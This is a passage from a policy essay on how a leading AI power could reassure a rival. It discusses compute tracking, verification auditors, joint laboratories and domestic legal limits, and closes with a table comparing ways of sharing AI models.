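The last condition matters most for reassurance and is the hardest to check. It covers future intentions as well as present ones. A government can't prove what its successor will want, but it can make preparations for an attack harder to hide. Brundage thinks tracking computing power is essential, because otherwise a government could prove that one project was harmless while rivals still suspected another.

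Checking these claims could expose trade secrets or military weaknesses. Brundage suggests neutral auditors who would confirm a claim without revealing all the evidence, and step-by-step exchanges in which each side discloses more as the other does. Even so, according to Patell and Guest's *Demonstrating Restraint*, verifying the properties of another country's AI systems is an unsolved technical problem that also requires better institutions.

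Rivals have worked on such problems together before. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, American and Soviet scientists tested whether they could reliably measure each other's underground nuclear explosions. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes a verification project at an American national laboratory, which could work with similar efforts abroad, such as one in Britain. Including Chinese scientists would be a modest first step towards finding hidden models, and wouldn't require either country to share a model.

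### Restraint at home

A leader too frightened to share anything could still signal benign intent by changing its own laws. Roseanne McManus and her co-authors explain why this can work when trust is very low. A rival has less opportunity to exploit a domestic reform than an arms cut, because the payoff from the reform depends mostly on whether the government wants it, while the payoff from an arms cut depends heavily on whether the rival also cuts.

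Let β be the share of a policy's payoff that doesn't depend on the rival. In one of their examples, a benign state gets 1 from a cooperative policy for its own sake and −0.1 from the opposite policy. If the rival exploits its cooperation, the part of the payoff that depends on the rival is −0.9, compared with 0 if neither cooperates. Even a state that is certain of being exploited will choose the cooperative policy when

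β − 0.9(1 − β) > −0.1β,

or when β is above 0.45. Beyond that point, a benign state no longer has to find a step that is neither too small nor too large, as it did in Kydd's model. It can make a dramatic reform at once.

Gorbachev's early reforms fit this account. He released the physicist and dissident Andrei Sakharov from internal exile in 1986, a year before the INF Treaty. Exit visas for Soviet Jews rose from 1,000 in 1986 to 80,000 in 1988. George Shultz wrote that Sakharov's release had impressed some of Gorbachev's harshest critics.

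A government's domestic policy reveals its foreign intentions only if the two tend to go together, and which policies are reassuring depends on who is watching. After a military coup in South Korea in 1961, a harsh crackdown on communists reassured Washington but would hardly have reassured Moscow. Beijing might learn little from an American law against using AI to spy on Americans, because a government can respect its own citizens' rights and still want to dominate another country. A law requiring Congress to approve offensive uses of AI abroad would be more relevant, though the earlier worries about secrecy and repeal would still apply.

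### How the designs compare

The ratings below are rough judgements that assume the leader is well ahead and the recipient has enough chips to use what it gets. Escrow and foreclosure guarantees could strengthen several of these designs, but they also have practical problems.

| Design | Cost to a dominance seeker | Can the leader reverse it? | What the recipient can check | Danger if the recipient is hostile |
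|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of the best model, once | Medium, because the leader can build another | No | The model, but not whether a better one exists | High |
| Older model with its data and methods | Medium | No | Most of what it receives | Medium |
| Joint laboratory | High, unless the leader also has a secret project | Partly, by withdrawing staff and chips | Work inside the laboratory, but little outside it | High |
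| Small reciprocal steps | Low at first | Usually, until it shares weights | Each step as it happens | Low at first |
| Money, medicines or supervised access | Low | Yes | Whether the benefits arrive | Low |
| Veto backed by split weights | High, unless the leader keeps a full copy | Not openly without breaking the deal | Whether its piece is needed, but not whether a full copy exists | Low to medium |
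| Domestic limits on AI | Medium, if courts and legislators enforce them | Yes, but usually in public | The law, but not secret military work | Very low |

The laboratory and the veto would require a country seeking dominance to give up the most, but both depend on being able to find something the leader wants to hide. Until the two countries can do that, sharing the older model is probably the best evidence of goodwill that China could check for itself. Domestic limits and joint work on verification could start sooner, because neither requires the United States to trust China with a model.
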